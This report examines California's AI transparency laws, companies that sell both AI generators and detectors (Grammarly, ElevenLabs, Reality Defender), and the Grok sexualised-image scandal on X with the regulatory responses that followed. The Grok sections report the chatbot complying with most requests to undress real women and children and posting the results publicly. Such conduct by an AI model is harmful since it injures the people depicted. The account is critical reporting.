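California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024. Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) reports that a later law, AB 853, delayed the Act's start from January to 2 August 2026. The Act requires providers to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation. Providers must also offer a free tool that lets people assess whether the provider's system made or altered a file, but the tool doesn't have to recognise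 any other company's output.

These duties at first applied only to generators with more than a million monthly users. On 30 September 2026 California enacted SB 1000, which removed that threshold with immediate effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). A small company that sells an image generator to Californians must now either supply a detector for it or direct users to another organisation's tool that can read the company's hidden disclosures. If the disclosure is a watermark with a secret key, the other organisation will need the company's help.

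The Act gives providers considerable freedom over the quality of the detection tool, since its section on detection sets no minimum accuracy (CalMatters, 2026). Providers must collect feedback on how well the tool works and act on what is relevant, and they may place reasonable limits on access to prevent misuse. These limits help protect a watermark, but they also let the seller decide, at least at first, which outsiders pose a risk.

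Later that August, Indicator and WITNESS examined 13 companies whose generators had enough traffic to fall under the original law. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own company's generator, according to Indicator. Google and Meta did not respond when a reporter asked whether they had complied by the deadline, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026).

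State and local lawyers can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, according to TechInformed. If a missing detector counts as one violation a day, a company that went a year without one would owe about $1.8 million. That could ruin a start-up but would be trivial for Google or Meta. The larger companies have more to fear from bad publicity, or from a court that counts each unmarked image as a violation.

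SB 1000 also dropped a duty to let users add a visible label. Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote both bills, argued that visible labels lead people to assume that anything without one is authentic, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). His worry is reasonable, given how many AI images the platforms miss. The change also spares companies some work. TechNet, a technology industry group, offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, and the committee recorded no opposition.

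The law now requires hidden disclosures to work with "widely recognized industry standards". Becker wanted to prevent companies from inventing marks that social networks couldn't read. The law doesn't name C2PA, but C2PA's standard is the obvious candidate. A committee on which generator companies hold most of the seats may therefore decide much of what counts as compliance.

From 1 January 2027 the Act will also require large platforms to let users inspect the provenance information attached to content, according to Senator Josh Becker's office's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). This requirement addresses the weakest part of the voluntary system.

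### How much of this only a generator company can do

There is a good case for having generator companies mark content, because only they can do it when the content is created. The Post notes that the alternative, software that guesses an image's origin from its appearance, has proved unreliable. The C2PA standard would have achieved very little if OpenAI and Google had refused to use it, and their membership of C2PA gives them a reason to adopt it.

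Critics reply that the companies have had years to make the system work. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, told Indicator that its March results confirmed the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". Brendan Quinn, who runs the International Press Telecommunications Council, said the platforms had the talent to adopt the standard immediately and lacked only the will to do so.

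The stronger accusation, that generator companies designed the system to be easy to ignore, doesn't fit the history well. C2PA published its first full specification in January 2022, two years before Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon began to join its steering committee. Adobe and Microsoft were members from the start, but so were the BBC and two chip companies. C2PA also couldn't force social networks to display the labels. The criticism fits the companies' conduct as platform owners much better, since Google and Meta could have shown the labels on YouTube and Instagram without anyone else's permission.

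Generator companies need to make the marks, but that doesn't mean they should also certify each other's products or be the only ones to measure how well their detectors work. C2PA began certifying products on the basis of companies' own declarations, and an outside laboratory could do that certification instead. Indicator's audits needed only some accounts and a few weeks of work, so a regulator could easily run them every month. Detection is harder to hand over, because a body that could read every company's watermark might also be able to forge them all.

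## Companies that sell both the generator and the detector

Grammarly began as a spelling and grammar checker and now sells tools for most stages of writing with AI. Its chatbot can write an essay, its detector can show which passages look like AI text, and its "humanizer" can rewrite them. It also offers Authorship, a report that shows a teacher how a document was written. Several companies that sell voice cloning also offer tools for detecting fakes. These companies can gain from both generating AI content and detecting it, and they decide how their detectors treat their own output.

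### Grammarly's detector and rewriting tools

Grammarly advertises its detector as 99% accurate and offers one-click rewrites of the phrases it flags. Its paid AI Rewriter tool sorts suspicious phrases into "almost always AI", "usually AI" and "sometimes AI", then suggests wording that AI uses less often, according to Grammarly's *AI Rewriter user guide*. The company's Authorship page promotes the detector with the line "Catch AI before your professor does".

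A single accuracy figure can obscure how often a detector wrongly flags human writing, the mistake that matters most to students. On a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, a detector that caught every AI text but wrongly flagged 2% of the human ones would be 99% accurate. Grammarly itself tells customers that AI detectors "can get it wrong".

Most companies worry that a public detector helps people evade it, but Grammarly sells that help as a feature. Some users have an honest reason to want it, since a student who wrote every word may still fear a false accusation. *Grammarly Revisited* (Barker, 2025), a review for Carleton College, points to findings that detectors are more likely to wrongly flag students whose second language is English. But a classmate who had a chatbot write the whole essay can use the same feature, and Grammarly earns the same subscription fee from both.

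Grammarly responds that its tools help students be open about using AI. It has put a notice about Authorship inside AI Rewriter to remind students about original work and attribution, and says it works with universities so that its tools "support rather than undermine academic goals".

### How Authorship classified rewritten text

Grammarly announced Authorship in August 2024 and planned to open a trial version in Google Docs that September. Authorship records what the writer types and pastes, and what Grammarly's own tools change. This should produce fewer false accusations than guessing from the style of a finished text, which is how OpenAI's withdrawn classifier worked.

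In November 2025, a writer at Plagiarism Today tried Grammarly's Authorship on his own work and on text he hadn't written, and published the results in *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* (2025).

| Text | What Authorship reported |
|---|---|
| An article he wrote in the usual way | 95% human: 92% typed, 3% corrected for spelling and grammar |
| An essay that Google's Gemini generated inside the document | 100% from an unknown source |
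| The Gemini essay after Grammarly's humanizer had rewritten it | "75% Typed by a Human" |
| An essay pasted from ChatGPT | AI-generated, from ChatGPT |
| A published article pasted from the web | Copied from a website |

The small print below the heading on the humanized essay, however, showed that the writer had typed 0% of the text and Grammarly's AI had rephrased 75%. The report still showed the rephrased text in green, the colour for human writing. A careful teacher could have discovered the AI use from the small print, the writing time of a minute or two, or a replay of the document being written. But Plagiarism Today pointed out that instructors often trust a headline percentage without looking further, and wrote that the result "gives the appearance of self-dealing".

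Grammarly's software had recorded exactly what happened, so the mistake lay in the heading that someone at the company had chosen for the record, not in detection. A few weeks earlier, Barker had also found that Grammarly's separate AI detector could "somewhat reliably" spot text rewritten by the company's humanizer, the kind of text that another Grammarly product presented as human.

The choice may have been innocent. An instructor's guide to Authorship lists a category called "Typed, then rephrased with Grammarly", which suggests that the designers had in mind a student who writes a paragraph and asks for help with the wording. Calling that paragraph human is defensible. The designers may not have considered someone pasting in a chatbot's essay and rephrasing it. The choice also suited the business, because a report that counted every rephrased sentence as AI would have made the rewriting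 tools risky for students to use.

Superhuman, which owns Grammarly, contacted the writer soon after he published and promised a change. He confirmed the change in December in Plagiarism Today's *Grammarly Updates Authorship, Improves Labeling*. Grammarly now labels rephrased text "AI-Generated or Rephrased with AI", under the main heading "Copied from a Source". Spelling and grammar corrections still count as human typing. Text that Gemini generates inside a document was still labeled unknown, which is a harder problem because nobody types or pastes it.

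Grammarly fixed the heading within weeks by moving a label, so there had been no technical obstacle. The company deserves credit for acting quickly, although it did so only after an outsider had published the problem. But a student who types her own paragraph and lets Grammarly rephrase it now seems to get a report that labels it as copied from a source. Plagiarism Today had suggested a separate yellow category for automated editing, which would have avoided both this error and the original one.

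The correction did not settle the broader complaint. In February 2026 Barker added a video in which Grammarly produces a complete essay with citations. *Grammarly Is a Cheating Machine*, a post on the philosophers' news site Daily Nous, responded that Grammarly gives students tools to cheat and tools to hide it, while advertising that more than 3,000 institutions trust it. The University at Buffalo gave its faculty a similar warning. Its demonstrator asked Grammarly's chatbot for "some help" with a paper on clowns in Shakespeare's tragedies and got the whole 500-word essay. Another Grammarly tool looked up the instructor by name and suggested changes to please her. Buffalo also recommends Grammarly to its staff for emails and course materials, so it objects to particular uses rather than to the company.

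Universities can buy Grammarly's products to support honest work, while students can buy them partly because they worry about what a university's detector will find. More suspicion in the classroom could therefore increase Grammarly's sales to both.

### ElevenLabs and the Biden robocall

Voice-cloning software learns a person's voice from a recording and reads any text aloud in that voice. ElevenLabs, one of the best-known voice-cloning companies, describes its precautions on its *Safety* page. It vets customers when they sign up, blocks attempts to clone celebrities and other high-risk voices, and requires a technical check before anyone can use its Professional Voice Cloning tool. Software and human reviewers look for violations. The company bans serious or persistent offenders and refers illegal activity to the police, but the page doesn't give the number of bans or referrals.

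ElevenLabs also offers a free detector that requires no login. It examines the first minute of a recording and estimates the probability that ElevenLabs' software made it, but it doesn't cover other companies' voices. When it finds a match, it prompts the user to explore similar voices in the company's library, according to ElevenLabs' *AI Speech Classifier*. This could help an investigator identify the voice, and it also advertises the product.

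ElevenLabs says in its user guide, *AI speech classifier*, that its detector has 99% precision and 80% recall on unmodified files. Recall is the share of ElevenLabs clips that the detector catches, so it misses one in five. Precision is the share of its positive results that are correct, and it depends on what share of the tested clips came from ElevenLabs. If the company measured precision on equal numbers of its own clips and others, the detector would wrongly flag about 0.8% of the others. Among 10,000 clips of which only 100 came from ElevenLabs, it would then catch 80 and wrongly flag about 80, so about half of its positive results would be wrong.

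Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received a robocall that sounded like President Biden and urged them not to vote until November. *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024) reported that Bloomberg obtained a recording from the state's attorney general and ran it through ElevenLabs' detector, which estimated a 2% chance that the company's software had made it.

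Pindrop, which sells voice-fraud detection, traced the call. *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024) describes the method. Pindrop's software removed silence and noise, reduced the sound to telephone quality, and cut the 39-second clip into 155 quarter-second segments. It scored each segment for signs of synthetic speech, then compared the pattern of flaws with those of 122 speech generators. The closest match, with a stated likelihood of 99%, was ElevenLabs or a system with similar components. Pindrop also ran the audio through ElevenLabs' own detector, which returned a likelihood of 84%.

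The fact-checking site PolitiFact repeated the exercise that March with the attorney general's recording and four free tools (Tuquero, 2024, *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing*).

| Tool | Recording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs' detector | Attorney general's copy, tested by Bloomberg and by PolitiFact | 2% likely to come from ElevenLabs |
| ElevenLabs' detector | Pindrop's cleaned copy | 84% likely to come from ElevenLabs |
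| AI or Not | Attorney general's copy | "Likely human" |
| PlayHT's detector | Attorney general's copy | Error message |
| DeepFake-O-Meter, from the University at Buffalo | Attorney general's copy | 69.7% likely to be AI |

By then Paul Carpenter, the New Orleans magician who made the fake Biden audio, had confirmed Pindrop's finding. He told NBC News that he made it in less than 20 minutes for $1. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted hiring him, according to Biometric Update's *Maker confesses to Biden audio deepfakes flagged by Pindrop*.

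The 2% result looks more like a technical failure than leniency towards a customer. A phone line removes much of the detail that a detector relies on, and another company's tool failed on the same recording. When ElevenLabs launched the detector, it said that further processing of a file reduces accuracy. But the company chose how to present a weak result, and "unable to tell" would have been more accurate for a noisy phone recording than the "very unlikely" that PolitiFact saw. The detector works best on clean files, which victims of phone scams are unlikely to have.

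A person familiar with the matter told Murphy and colleagues that ElevenLabs learned of Pindrop's findings that week, traced the user and then suspended the account. The company wouldn't comment on the case. It had a better way to find the culprit than any acoustic test, because customers type the words they want spoken and had to pay for cloning by credit card. If ElevenLabs kept the text, it could search for the words used in the call, which an outsider can't do.

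The company lost almost nothing by closing an account that had paid $1, so the ban is weak evidence of how it would treat a valuable customer. A company has more money at stake earlier, when it decides how many checks to require of every customer and how many moderators to hire. In the week of the suspension, ElevenLabs announced $80 million of new investment. It had 40 employees, five of whom worked on moderation, and its chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, said that 99% of the uses the company saw were positive. The platform had generated more than 100 years of audio in 12 months. Five people listening full time for a year could hear a little over 1% of that, so they would have to depend on software to select what they reviewed.

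ElevenLabs also controls when its generator and its detector change. On an earlier, undated version of the detector's page, the company warned that its public detector did not reliably classify audio from v3, a newer ElevenLabs model. In June 2026 the company began adding Google's SynthID watermark to its audio (Sood, 2026, *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google’s SynthID*), which should make detection less vulnerable to changes in the model.

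### What Consumer Reports found

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, compared six voice-cloning companies in March 2025: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its investigators used existing audio of an employee to try to clone the person's voice with each company's tool. ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify required them only to tick a box, or make a similar statement, confirming that they had the right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Descript made them record a spoken consent statement, which they judged easy to get round. Resemble AI also required more than a ticked box.

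Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Some coverage gives the number as five, counting the companies whose safeguards were easy to bypass rather than those with no meaningful safeguard.

Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the study was small and relied partly on companies' own reports, and that not all of the companies replied. Those limits matter less for the tick-box finding, because the investigators made the clones themselves. But the test covered only the cloning step, so it couldn't show whether a company would have caught a scammer later, when he generated pleas for bail money.

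ElevenLabs responded by listing its safeguards, including customer screening, a block on the voices of hundreds of public figures, and a voice check, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*. It also charged $5 for cloning. These measures would have done little to protect the employee. The block on public figures doesn't cover private people. The voice check applies to the high-fidelity tool, but the investigators got their clone by ticking a box, and a scammer imitating somebody's son over a bad phone line doesn't need high fidelity.

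ElevenLabs had a way to check consent but did not apply it to all of its cloning. Checking every clone would drive away some honest customers, particularly while competitors only asked users to tick a box. It could also shut out people who have lost their speech to illness and want to rebuild their voice from old recordings, a use that ElevenLabs promotes. A company could handle those cases individually, but that would take more staff.

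Consumer Reports recommended that companies require a unique spoken statement of consent and watermark their audio, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025). It also argued that selling a cloning tool with minimal safeguards may already break consumer protection law. In July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America took up that argument against Speechify, one of the four companies. Its *Speechify's Unfair and Deceptive Practices* (2026) accuses the company of enabling impersonation scams and urges people to ask their state attorneys general to investigate.

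### Resemble AI and the shortage of independent tests

Resemble AI sells voice cloning and also makes a detector, DETECT-3B-Omni, that checks audio from other companies' generators as well as its own. This makes it more like Grammarly than ElevenLabs, whose free detector recognises only ElevenLabs audio. A bank might pay more to detect cloned voices as they improve.

Resemble was more careful about who clones whom than one might expect if that motive governed its conduct. When Consumer Reports compared six companies, Resemble was one of only two that did more than have users tick a box. A single comparison of six companies can't establish a pattern, and a company that sells security has its own reason to look responsible. But the result suggests that a company's conduct can't be inferred from its business model alone.

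A buyer also needs to know whether the detector works. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* tested it on 5,120 real recordings and 5,120 fakes from eight open-source voice-cloning systems. The study compared accuracy across topics and across speakers' gender, age and region, and treated groups as equivalent if their accuracy differed by less than two percentage points. This is a useful check for unfairness, but a detector that was right only 70% of the time for every group would pass it. Two of the eight generators, Chatterbox and Chatterbox-Turbo, are Resemble's own. None was a closed commercial system such as ElevenLabs', so the test is little help to a bank worried about scammers who use ElevenLabs.

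PolitiFact's comparison was independent, but it used only one recording. V.S. Subrahmanian, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, told PolitiFact that his group had tested 14 free or off-the-shelf audio detectors and could not recommend any of them. Both tests date from early 2024, and voice generators and detectors have changed a lot since. A useful test today would send the recordings through a phone line before running the detector, and would report results separately for each generator, including the seller's own.

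### Detector companies that depend on generator companies

Reality Defender sells detection and has no voice generator to protect, but it gets many of the examples used to train its detector from companies whose output it judges. It announced partnerships with two voice-generation companies, ElevenLabs in July 2024 and PlayAI in April 2025. PlayAI, formerly PlayHT, was one of the four companies that Consumer Reports had criticised a month before that second partnership.

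Under the PlayAI deal, Reality Defender trains its detector on audio from PlayAI's models. PlayAI's chief executive, Mahmoud Felfel, said it would add "another layer of deepfake protection for our users". Biometric Update's *Deepfake detection partnerships span AI, academia, C-suite and celebrity content* was more sceptical. It described a trend in which AI companies develop a threatening technology and then embrace the technology that counters it, but still presented the deal as a win for Reality Defender.

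ElevenLabs supplied Reality Defender with more than 295 hours of synthetic speech, about 20% of the training data, according to ElevenLabs' *Advancing AI Safety with Reality Defender*. If both figures describe the same collection, it totals roughly 1,500 hours. Reality Defender said in the same piece that without ElevenLabs' contribution the data would be "significantly weaker" for detecting voices in practical use.

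Early access may matter more than volume. A detector developed without samples from a new voice model may miss its output, and scammers can start using the model on the day it launches. In *Why Reality Defender Partners with Generative AI Companies*, Regan describes analysing models before release as perhaps the most valuable part of these deals. In August 2025 Reality Defender (2025) announced early access to the models of a third voice company, Hume AI. ElevenLabs' own detector lagged behind its v3 model, so a head start of even a few weeks could prevent fraud.

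A generator company that gives a detector company access to its models gains some influence over the business that judges it. It could end the deal, delay access to the next model or supply unrepresentative samples, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. A detector company that relies on such access has a reason not to publish embarrassing results about its supplier. Reality Defender has praised ElevenLabs as "devoted to the safe and responsible development of AI technology" in *Expanding Audio Detection with ElevenLabs* (Shahriyari). Customers can't treat this praise as an independent verdict, though it doesn't prove that either company did anything improper. The security industry has a related problem with antivirus companies that pay for tests of their own products.

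Deals with voice-generation companies can also skew a detector's accuracy. It may become very accurate on voices made with the tools of companies that cooperate and stay weaker on the others, which a careful criminal would choose. Reality Defender's customers give it a reason to avoid this imbalance, because a bank that loses money to a cloned voice won't care which company's tool made it.

Detector companies depend only partly on the companies that make voice generators. Anyone can buy a subscription to a generator and record its output, and Pindrop had collected samples from more than 100 systems before it traced the Biden call. But a subscription doesn't include unreleased models, and a detector company's early access to those can end for reasons unrelated to detection. Three months after PlayAI signed its deal with Reality Defender, Meta bought PlayAI and took on its whole team, according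 to Biometric Update's *Meta acquires voice generator startup PlayAI*. Reality Defender could keep the recordings it already had, but Meta would decide whether it got early access to the team's next voices.

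## Grok: image generation and moderation under one owner

Elon Musk's company xAI had far more control over where its output went than ElevenLabs, which had no control over the phone network that carried the fake Biden call. xAI makes the Grok chatbot and owns X, the social network formerly called Twitter, where Grok has a public account. People on X could ask that account to alter a photo, and it posted the result publicly. The same corporate group therefore made the images, published them, judged whether they broke its rules and sold subscriptions to some of the people asking for them. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), and has since gone public.

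Common ownership should have made this misuse unusually easy to police. Grok's own account posted the images in reply to requests that the company could read, so identifying them did not require a watermark or a detector. The company could refuse requests, delete the images or suspend the accounts that asked for them.

### The wave of images and the response

In August 2025 xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" that let users of the Grok website generate adult content, including full nudity, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics. In December xAI built its image-editing tools into X and opened them to anyone with an account, according to *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin.

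On 31 December Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok's account had posted 311,762 images over the previous nine days. In the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, it posted over 4.4 million, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. Many users were asking it to undress real women and children or put them in sexual poses.

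On 9 January X limited the Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers. Three days later Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. X restricted the feature again on 14 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. X said that even subscribers could no longer use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing.

Conger and colleagues reported that after the block took effect, Grok's account ignored most requests for images of people in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the restrictions didn't cover Grok's own app or website. xAI promised a similar block in the app wherever such images were illegal, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the United States could still make them in the app.

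Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website in June 2026. xAI removed the ones WIRED had identified. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that Reuters had found Grok would still sexualise pictures of people when the user stated that the people pictured had not consented. These findings show that the abuse remained possible, but they don't measure how common it was.

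### How many images

Three groups measured the wave of Grok images on X. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to sort 525,000 images, and people checked a selection. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, used AI to help analyse a random sample. In *Grok Unleashed*, written for AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) used a Google model to describe each image and then checked 100 of the results by hand.

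| Study | Images examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |
| Bouchaud | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, most of them women |

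The percentages differ partly because they use different definitions. The Center counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, whether or not the person was real or had agreed to the picture, so none of the three totals is a count of victims.

Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account. At least a quarter of them asked for an image. About 95% were replies to other posts, and in nearly all cases the person mentioning Grok had not written the original post. That fits the complaint that strangers were altering other people's photos, but the sample also includes posts that only asked Grok a question.

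The most widely quoted number, 23,000 sexualised images of children, is an estimate. The Center found 101 such images in its sample of 20,000, or about one in 200, and applied that rate to all 4.6 million images. With sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could move it further. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives 23,000 as the minimum number of images of child sexual abuse, but the sample doesn't rule out a lower number. Some of the images may also fall outside the legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

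Bouchaud's sample, which provides a rough check, contained 30 images of girls and young women in minimal clothing who appeared to be 18 or younger. At that rate, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000. The two samples cover different days and use different criteria, so their rates could differ, but either rate implies thousands of such images in under two weeks.

### What the paywall changed

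Enforcement usually costs a company revenue, but the paywall could increase it, because anyone who wanted to keep using the tool had to subscribe. AI Forensics reported that verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. It concluded that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability".

The paywall still reduced the harm. If nobody had upgraded and subscribers had continued at the same rate, it would have cut the nine-day total from 4.4 million images to about 970,000. But it blocked people based on whether they paid, and an image does its victim the same damage whether or not the person who requested it subscribes.

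One argument for charging is that card payments link anonymous accounts to names, making abusers easier to trace. The argument has some merit. ElevenLabs found the maker of the Biden call among its paying customers. In July 2026, xAI sued a 67-year-old man in Texas, accusing him of using Grok to sexualise images of adults and children, according to 24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI après des demandes de deepfakes* (2026). But tracing helps only after the image exists, and the company could have checked users' identities without charging them, so traceability doesn't justify letting them continue.

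Refusing the requests worked better. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10% by 13 or 14 January. Some of that fall may have happened because only subscribers could still make requests, but AI Forensics took it as a sign that X had added safeguards. If so, xAI could prevent most of this abuse on X within days once it tried. Technical difficulty doesn't explain why the tool launched with so little protection, though it may explain the images that still got through.

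### What the company knew and what it gained

Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, according to two people who spoke to Siddiqui and colleagues. Someone who worked on Grok's image generator said users had been asking it to undress people since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of these requests. Users were complaining publicly by June, when one post drew more than 27 million views. If these accounts are right, managers had months of warning.

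The same investigation reported that xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. That figure also came from two sources, and it excludes X's content moderators. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. Herald Business, relaying a report in The Information, put the team at about six late in 2025 and said it had shrunk since. After the scandal, xAI advertised for more safety staff.

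Moderators at X found child abuse material mainly by matching uploads against a database of known images, a method that can't detect a picture Grok has just made. They also had trouble working out which team at xAI to contact. Because X and xAI shared an owner, the group could fix the problem at its source, but it evidently had no working arrangement for doing so.

Meanwhile, Musk was pressing staff to increase "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend talking to Grok. Worldwide downloads of the app from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same part of December. X's head of product announced record engagement on 6 January, without mentioning the images. Over 7 and 8 January, Musk published or reshared at least 30 posts celebrating Grok's growth and features, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Abusers didn't account for all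 of that growth, since Musk was also promoting a new model and worldwide news coverage probably led many people to download the app out of curiosity.

Spicy Mode is weaker evidence than it may seem. Many countries allow adult images of invented people, and a company can sell those without wanting anyone to humiliate a real person. But a company that sells them has more business to lose from strict filters. Two former employees told The Information that more than half of Grok's traffic involved adult content, according to Herald Business. If that is true, a filter that often refused lawful requests by mistake would have annoyed a large share of Grok's users. SpaceX told investors that xAI's models made 10 billion images and 2 billion videos a month in early 2026, but didn't say how much was adult content.

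These accounts suggest that the company put growth first and neglected the risks. They don't mention a written rule for trading safety against revenue, such as Meta's limits on how much revenue enforcement could cost.

In March 2026, French prosecutors said that the controversy over Grok's deepfakes "may have been deliberately generated" to artificially raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing planned for June, according to eNCA's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value*. The prosecutors alerted the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets.

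Musk's bikini post and his boasts about growth are consistent with this theory, but they are equally consistent with an owner who enjoyed the attention and didn't care about the consequences. The scandal was also expensive. SpaceX's listing documents put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic. Someone planning to inflate the company's value might have underestimated the cost, but the prosecutors have yet to publish evidence of a plan. Musk called their search of X's French offices and their summons a "political attack", according to AFP's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes to inflate X value*.

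### The company's defence

X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. He said that Grok refuses illegal requests, and that the company fixes the bug immediately when "adversarial hacking" produces something unexpected.

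The hacking explanation doesn't fit what happened on X in early January. AI Forensics found that plain requests worked, so users didn't need to get round any safeguard. Musk's remark about naked minors is also narrower than the complaint, since much of the material showed children in swimwear or underwear. The hacking explanation may fit some later cases better. In its suit against the man in Texas, xAI accuses him of bypassing Grok's guardrails, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026).

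Musk also argued that other chatbots and editing tools can alter images in the same way and that Britain was singling out his platform, as Nolan (2026) reported in *U.K. investigation into X over allegedly illegal deepfakes*. Such tools did exist long before Grok, but most of them leave users to share the images themselves, whereas Grok posted the result publicly, often beneath the victim's photo. David Thiel, formerly of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Siddiqui and colleagues that Grok "is just completely unlike how any other image altering (AI) service works".

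### X's reports on its own risks

Under the DSA, X must check each year for serious risks that its service creates, such as the spread of illegal content, and take steps to reduce them. It must also report to the European Commission before it adds a feature that could have a critical effect on those risks.

Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. One report described child abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as a "low risk item", on the grounds that X's controls were managing it. On protecting minors, the reports focused on age checks and children's access to the platform, which leaves out children who have never used X but whose photos are altered there by adults.

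According to AI Forensics, X's reports named generative AI in general as a significant source of risk, but they didn't assess Grok, the product X owned. X might argue that Grok is a separate service belonging to xAI. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links and concluded that Grok, which comes in three variants, is either part of X or a related system that X should have covered.

Surprise is an unlikely explanation for the omission. The Commission had sent X questions about Grok in September 2025, three months before the wave, according to IT-Online. xAI had also signed the safety chapter of a voluntary EU code, which commits it to identify risks from child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

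A company that writes its own risk report decides what the report covers. X's report left out the product that its owner was trying hardest to promote, and careful analysis of everything else couldn't make up for that omission.

### Britain's investigation and the gap in its law

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site.

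On 3 February Ofcom (2026) explained why it couldn't investigate how Grok's standalone service created illegal images. Britain's Online Safety Act covers services where users encounter each other's content, search services and services that publish pornography. A chatbot falls outside the Act if users interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't produce pornography. Even when the Act applies to a chatbot, it generally covers an image made without searching the internet only if users can share the image with each other on the service or the image is pornographic. When an image is covered because it is pornographic, the company's duty is to check users' ages.

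The same altered photo could therefore fall under Ofcom's rules if Grok posted it on X but not if Grok delivered it privately in the app. Parliament wrote the Act mainly for companies that host users' posts, whereas a generator makes the content itself. Other British laws cover part of this gap. Since 6 February it has been illegal to create or request such an image of someone without their consent, but that offence applies to the user. The data protection regulator is investigating X and xAI, including whether they built adequate safeguards into Grok.

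Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) announced on 14 October that the case would focus on illegal content. Ofcom had discovered that some accounts without age checks could reach pornography on X. After X fixed the fault, Ofcom set aside its inquiry into X's duties to protect children from harmful material, without making any findings. The fault had little to do with Grok, so the narrower case still covers the part most relevant to this report. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year but had not posted one on its case page by 2 December.

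### The EU's investigation and its new ban

The European Commission opened a case on 26 January. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether X submitted the report required before launch, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The case was still open in early December. It has a gap similar to the one in Ofcom's case because the DSA doesn't currently cover Grok's website and apps, as AI Forensics points out. Pressure on X could therefore move the abuse to another product with the same owner.

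The EU's AI Act has addressed that gap since 2 December 2026 by prohibiting AI systems made to create non-consensual sexual or intimate images or child abuse material. It also prohibits companies from putting a system on the EU market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), which describes the agreement lawmakers reached in May. The second rule matters more for a general tool like Grok, whose owner can truthfully say it has many other uses. The ban applies to the generator whether or not anyone shares the image on a social network. Violations carry the Act's highest level of penalties, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools*.

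Much will depend on what counts as reasonable. In March the European Parliament had proposed exempting systems with "effective" safety measures, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act*. A regulator could test effectiveness by checking whether the tool still produces the images. A company can defend its measures as reasonable even when some requests get through, and it holds most of the evidence about what else it could have done. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs another rule when it has yet to enforce the DSA in such a clear case of illegality.

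### France and the United States

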